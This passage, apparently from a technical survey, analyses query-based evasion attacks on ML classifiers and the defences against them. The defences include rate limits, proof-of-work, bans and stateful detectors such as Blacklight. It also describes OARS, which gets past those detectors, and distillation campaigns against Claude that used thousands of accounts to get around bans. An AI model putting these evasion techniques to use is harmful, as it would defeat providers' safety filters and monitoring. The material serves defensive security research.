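| Attack | Queries | Charge at $0.0024 per query | Accounts needed to finish in a day | Phone verifications |
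|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | $0.79 | 1 | $0.10 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | $4.20 | 2 | $0.20 |
| Convex blocked class, 1,000 features | 18,010 | $43 | 19 | $1.90 |
| The same with 10% of answers flipped | 158,000 | $379 | 158 | $15.80 |
| Early label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 2,700 | $270 |

The last column is a lower limit because the index tracks verifications, not finished accounts. The attacker also needs email addresses, software to fill in the registration forms, and enough different internet addresses that the accounts don't all appear to come from one place. But even if these made each account ten times as expensive, the attack on the convex filter would cost $19.

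To raise that cost to $1,000 with the rate limit alone, the provider would have to allow fewer than two queries per account per day, which honest users would not accept. At 1,000 queries per account per day, accounts would have to cost about $53 each for the attacker's cost to reach $1,000. A provider can raise the price of accounts by asking for a payment card or an identity document, or by giving new accounts a small quota that grows with age. These measures also put off some honest users, so a provider may prefer to reserve the strictest ones for accounts that already look suspicious.

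### Requiring computation before each answer

A provider can also require computing time from users. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make the user's computer solve a puzzle before it receives the answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that makes a hash function turn the whole string into a number beginning with a given count of zero bits. Finding one takes $2^z$ attempts on average for $z$ zeros, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

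The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the user seems to be learning. The provider trains between 50 and 250 additional models on its own data and has them vote on each query. An answer reveals little about the training data if nearly all the models agree, and more if they disagree. The server adds up these amounts for each user and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

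Dziedzic and colleagues accepted delays that made ordinary users wait up to twice as long. In their tests on three data sets, a simulated ordinary user waited only 3% to 23% longer, while attackers who tried to copy the model by sending unrelated pictures waited 40 to 290 times as long. On CIFAR-10, 9,000 queries took the ordinary user 182 seconds instead of 148, and took such an attacker 23,921 seconds.

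That is still less than seven hours of computing. An attacker can spread the puzzles over ten computers and finish in about 40 minutes, while an honest user with a slow phone has to solve each puzzle on it. The defence also hardly affects attackers whose queries look ordinary. One who had 8,000 suitable pictures waited 163 seconds instead of 132 and got a copy that was 91.7% accurate, the highest accuracy of any attack on that data set.

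Dziedzic and colleagues tested the puzzles against model copying, not evasion. Evasion queries cluster at the decision boundary, where the voting models are likely to disagree, so the puzzles could quickly become hard. The results for the tested attack most similar to evasion are less encouraging. That attack starts from 150 genuine pictures and alters them step by step. The puzzles increased its running time from 148 to 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 833 to 6,424 seconds on photographs of house numbers.

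Extra accounts weaken this defence even more than they weaken a rate limit. If the work per query starts at one unit and doubles after every 100 suspicious queries, an attacker who sends 1,000 such queries from one account does 102,300 units of work. Sending 100 from each of ten accounts takes only 1,000 units. Dziedzic and colleagues propose setting the work for each query by what that query alone reveals, but leave testing this to future work. Their scheme would make splitting queries across accounts useless, but an honest user with an unusual picture would face a hard puzzle on the first query.

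### Replacing the model

An attacker's knowledge of a model's decision boundary becomes less useful if the provider changes the model. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) keeps a pool of models and answers each query with one of them. An attacker who guesses the size of the pool can use patterns in the predictions to work out which model gave each answer, so the defence also replaces the entire pool after a set number of queries, $Q_{\max}$.

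A small $Q_{\max}$ leaves the attacker less time, but training new models takes a while. If the provider has $K$ pools in reserve, each answer takes $T_q$ seconds and training a pool takes $T_n$ seconds, the reserve never runs out as long as

$$K\,Q_{\max}\,T_q>T_n .$$

Suppose training takes ten hours, answering a query takes a hundredth of a second and five pools are in reserve. The provider can replace the pool at most once every 720,000 queries. If the attacker were the only user, they could run the attack on the convex filter about 40 times in that interval. On a busy service where the attacker sends 1% of the queries, each pool answers only 7,200 of the attacker's queries, so the models change twice during the attack. A typical RayS attack takes 328 queries, so it can easily finish within one interval in both cases.

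The attacker doesn't have to start over when the provider changes models, because inputs that evade one model often transfer to others trained for the same task. Under Vorobeychik and Li's model, 94% of evading inputs would transfer between two classifiers that disagree on 6% of inputs. That figure is probably too high for inputs just past the old boundary, since a small shift in the boundary would put them back on the blocked side. The attacker can compensate by moving an input a little further across, though this takes it further from what the attacker wanted to send. The share that transfers then depends on how differently the provider trains successive pools of models, and making them very different would probably reduce accuracy.

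HopSkipJump can also continue after a change of models, because it estimates a new gradient in every round and the attacker can find the new boundary with a few queries. In ImageNet tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, only 7% of its queries went into measuring distances to the boundary. Replacing models does more harm to a spammer who wants to keep sending one successful message for months, because they have to check it, and perhaps repair it, every time the pool changes.

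### When blocked queries lead to bans

So far every query has had the same price. On a platform that punishes forbidden uploads, an attacker who sends $Q_{\text{total}}$ queries, of which the filter flags $Q_{\text{flagged}}$, pays

$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional cost of one that the filter flags. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the ratio from the rules of two platforms in 2023. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload 1,000 photos to a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after repeated violations. From this they concluded that a flagged query costs the attacker between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

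Such rules would greatly increase the number of accounts needed to attack the convex filter, because most of the attack's queries are used to confirm that messages are still blocked. If the attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the attack could use up as many as 2,573 accounts, costing $257, instead of 19.

The attacker can respond by approaching the boundary from the safe side. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. To find the highest floor from which an egg survives, someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. In the two-feature spam example, the spammer can start at $(0,6)$ and add 0.25 mentions of the product's name with each query. The eleventh query, $(2.5,6)$, is the first that the filter blocks. Binary search located the boundary just as precisely with five queries, but two were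 blocked.

With a second egg, the climber can take large steps until the first one breaks and then small steps within the last large one. For a line divided into 10,000 intervals, the searches compare as follows:

| Search | Queries, at most | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 14 | about 7 on average |
| Large steps, then small steps | about 200 | 2 |
| Small steps only | 10,000 | 1 |

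The two-stage search makes five fewer flagged queries than binary search but 186 more ordinary ones, so it is cheaper once a flagged query costs more than about 37 times as much as an ordinary one. Taking only small steps avoids one more flagged query but adds up to 9,800 ordinary ones, which is barely worthwhile even at the top of the estimated range for this cost ratio.

Gradient estimation is harder to disguise, because the filter flags about half of its random probes whatever the attacker does, and each probe yields only one bit of information. Measuring a distance in small steps yields about 13 bits for a single flagged query, so Debenedetti and colleagues replaced HopSkipJump's probes with distance measurements. Flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.56, from about 950 to 610, but unflagged ones rose from about 800 to 1.1 million. At seven flags per account, the attacker needs 88 accounts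 instead of 137, but with a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the attack takes almost two weeks. Combining a ban with a rate limit therefore forces this attacker to use either more accounts or more time, which neither measure would do alone.

The change helps RayS more because RayS spends most of its queries on measuring distances. It doesn't always need an exact distance, so the search can stop as soon as the new direction is clearly better than the old one. On ImageNet, this shortcut and two-stage searches together cut the attack's flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and its unflagged queries by 8%, so the attack cost less whatever the price of each kind of query.

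Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had rated as unsafe. The detector flagged 172 of the 225 queries made by the ordinary version, and 79 of the 311 made by the version with small steps. The small steps added few queries because image files store brightness in whole numbers, which leaves at most 255 steps to try. This rounding also made the attack less precise. The final pictures differed visibly from the originals, by up to 32 brightness levels, but their content was still recognizable.

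Under rules like Facebook's, the ordinary attack would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. At eight cents per verification, those accounts would cost $2.00 and $0.96, so at these prices the attacker gains little from the redesign. The provider also can't make its rules much stricter without hurting honest users. If it counts every flag as a violation and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, an honest user will on average reach ten violations, and a 30-day restriction, after a thousand uploads.

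### A campaign through thousands of accounts

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported mass querying of its Claude models by competitors who wanted to train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. They got around account limits in the way an attacker trying to evade a filter would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 850 per account, which a limit of 1,000 a day would have allowed. Anthropic looks for such campaigns in account metadata and irregular activity. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the typical sign as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of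 times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Bans didn't end the Alibaba campaign, because when Anthropic closed a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which had used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic later made the answers less useful for training. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) put the resulting drop in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent, and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributed the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

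## How does a defender recognize an attack from its sequence of queries?

Repeated variations of the same prompt helped reveal the campaigns against Anthropic's models. Attacks on image classifiers also involve series of nearly identical pictures. Ordinary users rarely send such series, so a stateful detector can use them to recognize an attack.

### Why attack queries look alike

The three operations that make up most attacks produce queries that are nearly copies of one another, since binary search closes in on one point and the other two work only over short distances. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared consecutive queries in attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that they were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs.

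A provider can make the spammer's search by hand less effective by refusing near-copies. Suppose the filter doesn't answer any message less than 0.8 from an earlier one. It answers the first three queries, $(0,6)$, $(2,6)$ and $(3,6)$, but not the fourth, $(2.5,6)$, which is 0.5 away from two of them. The spammer then knows only that the boundary along the first feature lies between 2 and 3. Along the second feature, the search likewise ends when the filter refuses $(4,0.75)$. The best message found is $(2,6)$, which costs 4 instead of the 3.5 from the full search.

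The spammer still evades the filter, at a slightly higher cost. Image attackers usually need more precision, because many attacks start from a picture of something else, and a coarse search leaves much of that picture visible. The method also needs inputs with many features. With only two features, ordinary messages would constantly be within 0.8 of each other. Unrelated photographs almost never match pixel by pixel.

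### The parts of a detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the components that stateful detectors share. When a user uploads a picture, a feature extractor turns it into a shorter description, such as a list of numbers or hashes. The system compares this description with those of past queries and calculates how similar the closest ones are. It also stores the new description for comparison with later queries. If the similarity passes a threshold, the provider refuses to answer or closes the account. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual.

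Unlike noise, detecting similar queries doesn't change ordinary users' answers unless the detector flags a query by mistake. A stricter threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more ordinary ones. The provider eventually has to delete old entries from its store of past queries to limit its size, and a patient attacker can wait for that.

### A precursor for model extraction

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for attempts to copy a model. For each new query, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copying attacks often create new queries by shifting old ones by a fixed amount, which puts spikes in the curve. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector uses a standard statistical test to measure how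 well they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks 20 to 40 queries after they switched from genuine to artificial pictures, with no false alarms. Detection was harder on road signs, where one attack happened to use a step size that fitted the bell curve. A threshold strict enough to catch that attack caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly while approaching it.

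An attacker can also restore the curve by adding dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries, and they acknowledged that spreading the attack over enough accounts would avoid detection. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that PRADA is insensitive to newer attacks such as KnockoffNets, which copy a model by sending it ordinary photographs.

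### A learned measure of similarity

Dummy queries help an attacker much less if the detector checks only whether a new query has close neighbours among earlier queries, because those neighbours stay close whatever else the attacker sends. Chen and colleagues used this principle to detect evasion attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

A defender first needs a good way to measure how close two queries are. Pixel distance is a poor measure, because an attacker can change the pixels a lot without changing what the picture shows. Adding 0.05 to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture brightens it slightly but moves it a distance of $0.05\sqrt{3072}$, or 2.77. By comparison, the nearby points that the label-only version of NES normally queries are about 0.03 away.

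Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the encoder $E$, to turn each picture into 256 numbers that reflect its content. Training uses a picture $x_i$ with an altered copy $x_p$, and two different pictures $x_j$ and $x_n$, and minimizes

$$\lVert E(x_i)-E(x_p)\rVert^2+\max\bigl(0,\;m^2-\lVert E(x_j)-E(x_n)\rVert^2\bigr).$$

The first term pulls the copy towards the original, and the second pushes different pictures apart until they are at least $m=\sqrt{10}$ from each other. Chen and colleagues made the copies using eight alterations, including shifts, rotations, noise and changes in brightness. The provider has to store only the 256 numbers, which saves space and means it doesn't have to keep users' pictures.

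For each query, the detector calculates the mean distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account, and flags the query if the mean is below a threshold. Averaging over more neighbours allows a larger threshold at the same false positive rate, but it also lets the attacker make more queries before the detector can react. The benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if they arrived in random order. That is 50 false alarms in 50,000 pictures, and each could lead to an honest user losing their account. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

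They then ran two label-only attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. Both always succeeded eventually. On average, NES took 325,200 queries and set off the detector 6,377 times per success, while Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set it off 288 times. If the provider closes the account at each detection, the attacker needs roughly as many accounts as there are detections.

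Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, applied the same detector to attackers who misuse a classifier for a different task, and their analysis accounts for these numbers. The detector empties its store after each detection and needs $k$ stored queries before it can flag another. With $k=3$, for example, ten queries can cause at most two detections. In general, $Q$ queries cause at most

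$$D=\left\lfloor\frac{Q}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

detections. For Boundary Attack, $14{,}720/51$ gives 288, and for NES the formula agrees with the reported average to within rounding. The detector therefore caught both attacks as often as it possibly could.

The defense in effect limits attackers, but not honest users, to about 50 queries per account. At ten cents per account, an attacker would spend about $29 on accounts for Boundary Attack and about $638 for NES.

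### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks on their own detector. In query blinding, the attacker alters each query so that it looks unlike earlier ones, then infers from the answer how the classifier would have classified the original. In the simplest version, the attacker brightens or rotates the picture and assumes that its label stays the same.

This assumption often fails near the boundary, where a small alteration can change the label. NES failed in at least 93% of attempts with shifts, rotations or added noise, but did better with brightness changes. The table shows the most informative results, with queries and detections averaged over successful attacks. The last column is for a simpler detector that compares pixels directly.

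| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Detections with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | not reported |
| Local substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | not reported |

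Brightness changes did not hide the attack from the learned encoder, which again produced about as many detections as possible (264 and 481). NES caused fewer detections than before only because Chen and colleagues had also changed its settings to use fewer queries. The large brightness changes hid most of the attack from the pixel detector. This comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because its training had included brightness changes.

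The attacker trains the auto-encoder, a neural network, to produce many versions of a picture that differ strongly from one another in their pixels but keep the same label. The attacker checks the labels with their own classifier, which Chen and colleagues trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. With this kind of blinding, NES caused 97 of a possible 262 detections, so each account lasted about 138 queries instead of 51.

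In the last attack, the attacker queries points scattered around the picture, trains a small substitute model on the answers and uses that model to compute the evading picture. This attack caused the fewest detections, but 86% of attempts failed, and failed attempts used as many queries as successful ones. If they also used up as many accounts, each evading picture takes about 590 accounts.

Blinding is more powerful if the provider returns scores. Suppose the spammer wants the score of $(2,6)$ from the two-feature filter without sending that message. The spammer sends $(5,6)$ and $(6,6)$ and gets 8 and 11. One more mention of the product's name therefore adds 3 to the score, so $(2,6)$, which has three fewer mentions than $(5,6)$, must score $8-9=-1$, which is correct. Neural networks are close enough to linear over short distances for a similar trick to work. The two queries lie close together,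 but one close neighbour hardly lowers an average distance over 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that NES could get past their detector in this way, and they recommend the detector only for services that return labels alone.

The detector also depends on keeping the encoder secret, since an attacker who knew it could train an auto-encoder to fool it. An attacker could try to learn about the encoder from bans, but Chen and colleagues calculate that each ban reveals only about 5.6 bits of information. If the provider delays the ban until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits, but an attacker may get up to twice as many answers from each account.

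### What avoiding detection would cost

Chen and colleagues estimated how much time or money an attacker would need when using a single account and always knowing when the next query would set off the detector. If the provider deletes each query after 100 hours, the attacker can wait 100 hours whenever detection is imminent. The best blinded attack would need 97 such waits, or 9,700 hours (more than a year). If the provider instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push them out by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures each time. That takes 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, compared with $20 for the attack without the defence.

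The storage costs the provider little. A user who constantly sent the 1,800 queries per minute that Google allowed would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost 14 cents a month to store.

An attacker with more than one account can avoid most of this expense. Ninety-seven accounts at ten cents each cost $9.70, and the attacker then doesn't have to wait or flush anything. So the figures of a year and $1,500 apply only when new accounts are expensive or impossible to get.

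### How Blacklight compares fingerprints

A provider can catch attackers who switch accounts by comparing each query with everybody's past queries. This requires a very fast comparison. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took Li and colleagues 23 minutes. Their detector, Blacklight, instead reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 hashes, in four steps:

- It rounds the pixel values. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and Blacklight divides it into steps of 50, so most tiny changes disappear.
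- It writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such windows.
- It applies a cryptographic hash function to each window. The result looks like a random number, but the same window always gives the same number.
- It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint, and flags the picture if more than 25 of them also occur in the fingerprint of any single earlier query.

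This example of the procedure uses pictures of eight pixels, windows of three pixels and fingerprints of three hashes. Picture A has the values 48, 60, 130, 210, 220, 90, 40 and 170. Picture B is an attacker's variation of A in which each value differs by at most 3, and the first rises from 48 to 51. Picture C is unrelated. The hashes are invented two-digit numbers.

| Picture | Rounded values | Hashes of the six windows | Fingerprint |
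|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 3 | 17, 83, 42, 91, 08, 65 | 91, 83, 65 |
| B | 1 1 2 4 4 1 0 3 | 96, 83, 42, 91, 08, 65 | 96, 91, 83 |
| C | 4 0 1 2 0 3 4 1 | 54, 17, 38, 72, 26, 79 | 79, 72, 54 |

All eight pixels of B differ from A's, but only the first rounds to a different value, which changes one window. Two of the three hashes in B's fingerprint still match A's, so Blacklight flags B. Picture C happens to share the window 0 1 2 with A, but that window's hash, 17, is too low to be in either fingerprint.

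To find matches quickly, Blacklight keeps a table that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries that contain it. It looks up a new picture's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears. The time this takes hardly depends on how many queries are stored.

An attacker who knew where the rounding steps are could change pixel values just enough to cross them. Blacklight therefore adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel before rounding. For example, with a salt of 30 on the first pixel, 48 and 51 become 78 and 81, which round to the same value.

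Li and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the probability of a match. If $D$ of the $N$ windows differ between two pictures, and Blacklight keeps $S$ hashes and requires more than $T$ matches, this probability is at most

$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}},$$

which is the chance that more than $T$ out of $S$ randomly drawn windows are unchanged. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the bound is about 44% if half of the windows differ and less than 0.1% if 70% do. Two unrelated photographs usually differ in nearly all of them.

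### Blacklight's results

In the final version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, on average within eight queries for all but Boundary Attack, which took 18 to 42. When the provider rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Boundary Attack got answers to more than a third of its queries on three of the classifiers but failed even with a million queries. Most of those answers probably came early, while the pictures it sent still differed greatly from one another.

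Checking a CIFAR-10 picture against a million stored fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify it. The fingerprints filled about two gigabytes. With a shared store of that size, the encoder of Chen and colleagues would take 12 seconds per query, and PRADA would take 3.4 seconds.

Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the test pictures of all four tasks. It was 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures, 0.37% on average across sets of 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 keywords, and 1.74% on still frames from videos. Li and colleagues had first removed exact duplicates, about 1,000 per Flickr keyword, which Blacklight would also flag. A provider could safely exempt exact duplicates, since the classifier would only repeat an answer it had already given.

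Even rates this low would produce many wrong rejections on a large platform. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million pictures a day for Facebook, and a rate of 0.37% would wrongly reject 1.1 million of them. The real number would probably be higher, because each picture could collide with far more than a million others.

Blacklight also works for text in principle. Li and colleagues replaced each word with a list of numbers and hashed the numbers. On film reviews, Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of the queries in three attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

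### Attempts to get past Blacklight

Li and colleagues tried to hide the attacks by adding noise to the pictures or by shifting, rotating and enlarging them. They report that Blacklight detected every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. In these tests, however, an attack counted as detected after one flagged query, and a single rejected query hardly slows an attacker down. Feng and colleagues provide stronger evidence, having confirmed in their own tests that simple query blinding fails against Blacklight.

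A cleverer attacker can target the fingerprint directly. Altering one in every 20 values by a full rounding step changes every window. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that means changing about 153 of the 3,072 values by 50 brightness levels each. But the attacker needs a new pattern for each query, because every picture has to differ from all earlier ones. In the first version of the paper, attackers who allowed no shared hashes exceeded the permitted change after 23 queries. Those who allowed as many matches as the threshold tolerates reached 533 queries. Without a defence, HopSkipJump needed about 1,200 on average.

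The final version tested a similar attack against a provider that used no salt for the rounding. The attack succeeded in at most 25% of attempts, and in none after the provider added the salt. Li and colleagues then told the attacker the window length and the size of the rounding steps, but not the salt. The attacker could now avoid detection, but only by making changes so large that the answers no longer helped to locate the boundary, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

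Blacklight did worse when the attacker could change pictures more. With three times the usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, it detected 55% of HopSkipJump attacks. Lowering the detection threshold from more than 25 matching hashes to more than 15 raised this to 80%, with a false positive rate of 0.74%.

Blacklight has to empty its store from time to time, so an attacker can also stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. HopSkipJump needed 1,092 resets on average to evade the CIFAR-10 classifier this way, or about three years if the provider resets the store once a day. An attack that needs fewer queries could finish sooner. At roughly one answer a day, RayS, which typically took 328 queries on ImageNet, would finish in eleven months. The attacker could also work on many pictures at the same time, because unrelated pictures don't match each other.

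### Shared stores and separate ones

Two other detectors combine the same parts differently. One, *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023), uses a perceptual hash, designed to change little between pictures that look alike. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths the picture, converts its colours to another format and computes the hash from local patterns of light and dark. A standard perceptual hash raised too many false alarms when Li and colleagues tried it, wrongly flagging more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

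IIoT-SDA protects a classifier that detects malware in industrial equipment. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like pixels in an image, and uses a trained encoder to compare the program with earlier ones.

| Detector | Store | What it compares | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | one per client | distribution of pixel distances | raises an alarm |
| Learned encoder (2019) | one per account | mean distance to 50 nearest queries | closes the account |
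| Blacklight | shared | number of matching hashes | rejects the query |
| PIHA | shared | distance to the nearest perceptual hash | rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA | one per account | distance to 11 nearest queries | rejects the query |

The choice of store matters most when the attacker has many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues let attackers open a new account after every ban. The next table gives the share of attack queries that each detector flagged, with the attack's success rate in brackets.

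| Attack | PRADA | Learned encoder | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 0.8% (97%) | 1.8% (97%) | 98.3% (0%) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.8% (86%) | 1.0% (86%) | 64.4% (0%) |
| HopSkipJump | 0.9% (100%) | 1.7% (100%) | 97.1% (0%) |
| SurFree | 0.9% (100%) | 1.9% (100%) | 96.8% (0%) |

The learned encoder can flag at most one query in 51, so an attacker who can replace accounts gets answers to nearly all queries. Li and colleagues point out that such an attacker can avoid bans entirely by moving to a new account after 30 queries.

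With a shared store, one user's queries can cause the service to reject another user's. If two people upload near-identical versions of a popular picture, the second may get no answer. Someone could exploit this by submitting many near-copies of a picture they want the service to refuse. A shared store would also work poorly for email, where honest senders routinely send almost the same newsletter to thousands of people.

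With a shared store, rejecting queries makes more sense than banning accounts. An honest user who is wrongly flagged then loses one answer instead of an account, and the attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. This works only if the detector flags nearly all attack queries, since the attacker keeps the answers to the rest. Li and colleagues also considered giving flagged users misleading answers, but decided against it because plausible false answers take more computation and a mistake could give the attacker a true one.

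An attacker whose query is rejected learns immediately that it was too similar to an earlier one, and loses only that query instead of an account. Feng and colleagues later used such feedback to defeat all four evasion detectors described here.

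## How do attackers avoid detection by query similarity?

Blacklight rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones, so an attacker can learn whether a query was different enough by seeing whether it gets an answer. Feng and colleagues used this information in an attack that first measures how far apart queries have to be, and then searches for an evading input while keeping that distance.

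Chen and colleagues thought a similar leak through account bans would be too slow to matter, because exploiting it would probably take thousands of accounts. Blacklight and PIHA reject individual queries instead of banning accounts, so an attacker can test the threshold with only one query.

Suppose again that the spam filter refuses any message less than 0.8 from an earlier one, and that the spammer doesn't know this threshold. To find it, the spammer sends pairs of messages, each pair far from all the others. The filter answers both messages when they are 1 apart, refuses the second when they are 0.5 or 0.75 apart, and answers both again at 0.875. After these eight messages, the spammer knows that the threshold lies between 0.75 and 0.875. In the previous section, the filter refused $(2.5,6)$ and the spammer settled for $(2,6)$ at a cost of 4. Now the spammer tries $(2.5,5.25)$, which is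 0.9 away from both $(2,6)$ and $(3,6)$. The filter answers, and the message passes at a cost of only 3.75.

### Measuring the threshold

Feng and colleagues' attack, OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), adds two stages to an existing attack. In the first, the attacker uses binary search to tune the size of the random changes. For each size, they send a batch of queries, usually 20. If the detector rejects more than a tolerated share, typically between 0% and 5%, the changes are too small and the attacker tries larger ones. Otherwise they try smaller ones. For NES on CIFAR-10, the search starts with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5 and takes ten steps, so 200 queries narrow the range to a width of less than 0.001.

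In the second stage, the attacker runs the attack with the tuned size and replaces each rejected query with a new random one. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector compares pictures, or even whether one exists. The method assumes only that larger changes lead to fewer collisions.

To avoid detection, the many random queries around a picture must be far from each other as well as from the picture. Queries that are far enough from the picture are usually far enough from each other too, because with thousands of pixel values, two random changes of length $r$ are almost perpendicular, so the two altered pictures are about $\sqrt2\,r$ apart.

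Blacklight counts matching hashes instead of measuring distance, but quite small changes get past it. Because it rounds brightness in steps of 50 levels from a secret starting point, a pixel value that changes by $m$ levels has a chance of $m/50$ of rounding differently. If the values change by $m$ levels on average, the share of windows of length $w$ that stay the same is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{50}\right)^{w}.$$

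With Blacklight's CIFAR-10 settings ($w=20$), this gives:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average change, in brightness levels | Windows unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 10.2 | 1% |

Blacklight flags a query when more than half of the hashes match. The first row shows the noise NES usually uses, which explains why Blacklight catches NES so easily. Collisions are very unlikely in the last row. Noise of 0.05 equals the largest change these tests allow per pixel, but that limit applies only to the final picture, so the attacker can use larger changes while searching.

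### Wider probes and coarser searches

OARS changes each of the three operations that most attacks combine. For gradient estimation, the attacker replaces the usual very short probes with longer ones. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, Feng and colleagues searched for a probe length between 1.5 and 5. The shortest of these probes changes pixel values by only about 0.8 brightness levels on average, but it changes about 55% of Blacklight's windows because Blacklight uses longer windows on ImageNet ($w=50$). If the detector keeps rejecting probes, the attacker eventually stops sending replacements and averages over the probes that received answers, even if there is only one.

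Attackers also take longer steps, because a short one would make the new picture too similar to the last. They look for the shortest step that the detector accepts, and after a rejection they try a step along a different estimate of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues set the step for NES to 0.1 per pixel, twice the permitted change, so after the attack cuts the picture back to the limit, nearly every pixel value is at one end of its permitted range.

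Attackers have to stop their binary search for the boundary earlier, because its queries get closer together with every halving. When the detector rejects a query, the attacker goes back to the previous one and continues the attack from there. This requires no extra queries, but leaves the attacker at a point further from the boundary.

Attacks without gradient estimation need fewer changes. Square Attack normally recolours one square at a time, which leaves most of the image unchanged. The OARS version first looks for the smallest number of squares that avoids collisions, then recolours several at once.

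### Tests on four detectors

Feng and colleagues tested OARS against Blacklight, PIHA, IIoT-SDA and Chen and colleagues' learned encoder. They used six attacks: NES, Square Attack, HopSkipJump, SurFree, Boundary Attack and QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random changes from a smaller set of patterns. The four datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, photographs of 307 celebrities and industrial malware. Each attack was run on 100 inputs with up to 100,000 queries per input, and the detector stayed on throughout. Changes to images were limited to 0.05.

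The table shows the success rates of the OARS versions of six attacks against Blacklight, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to make the model output a particular wrong label, while any wrong label was enough for the other three. NES and Square Attack used the model's scores, and the other four used only its labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Celebrity photographs |
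|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square Attack | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
| HopSkipJump | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary Attack | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

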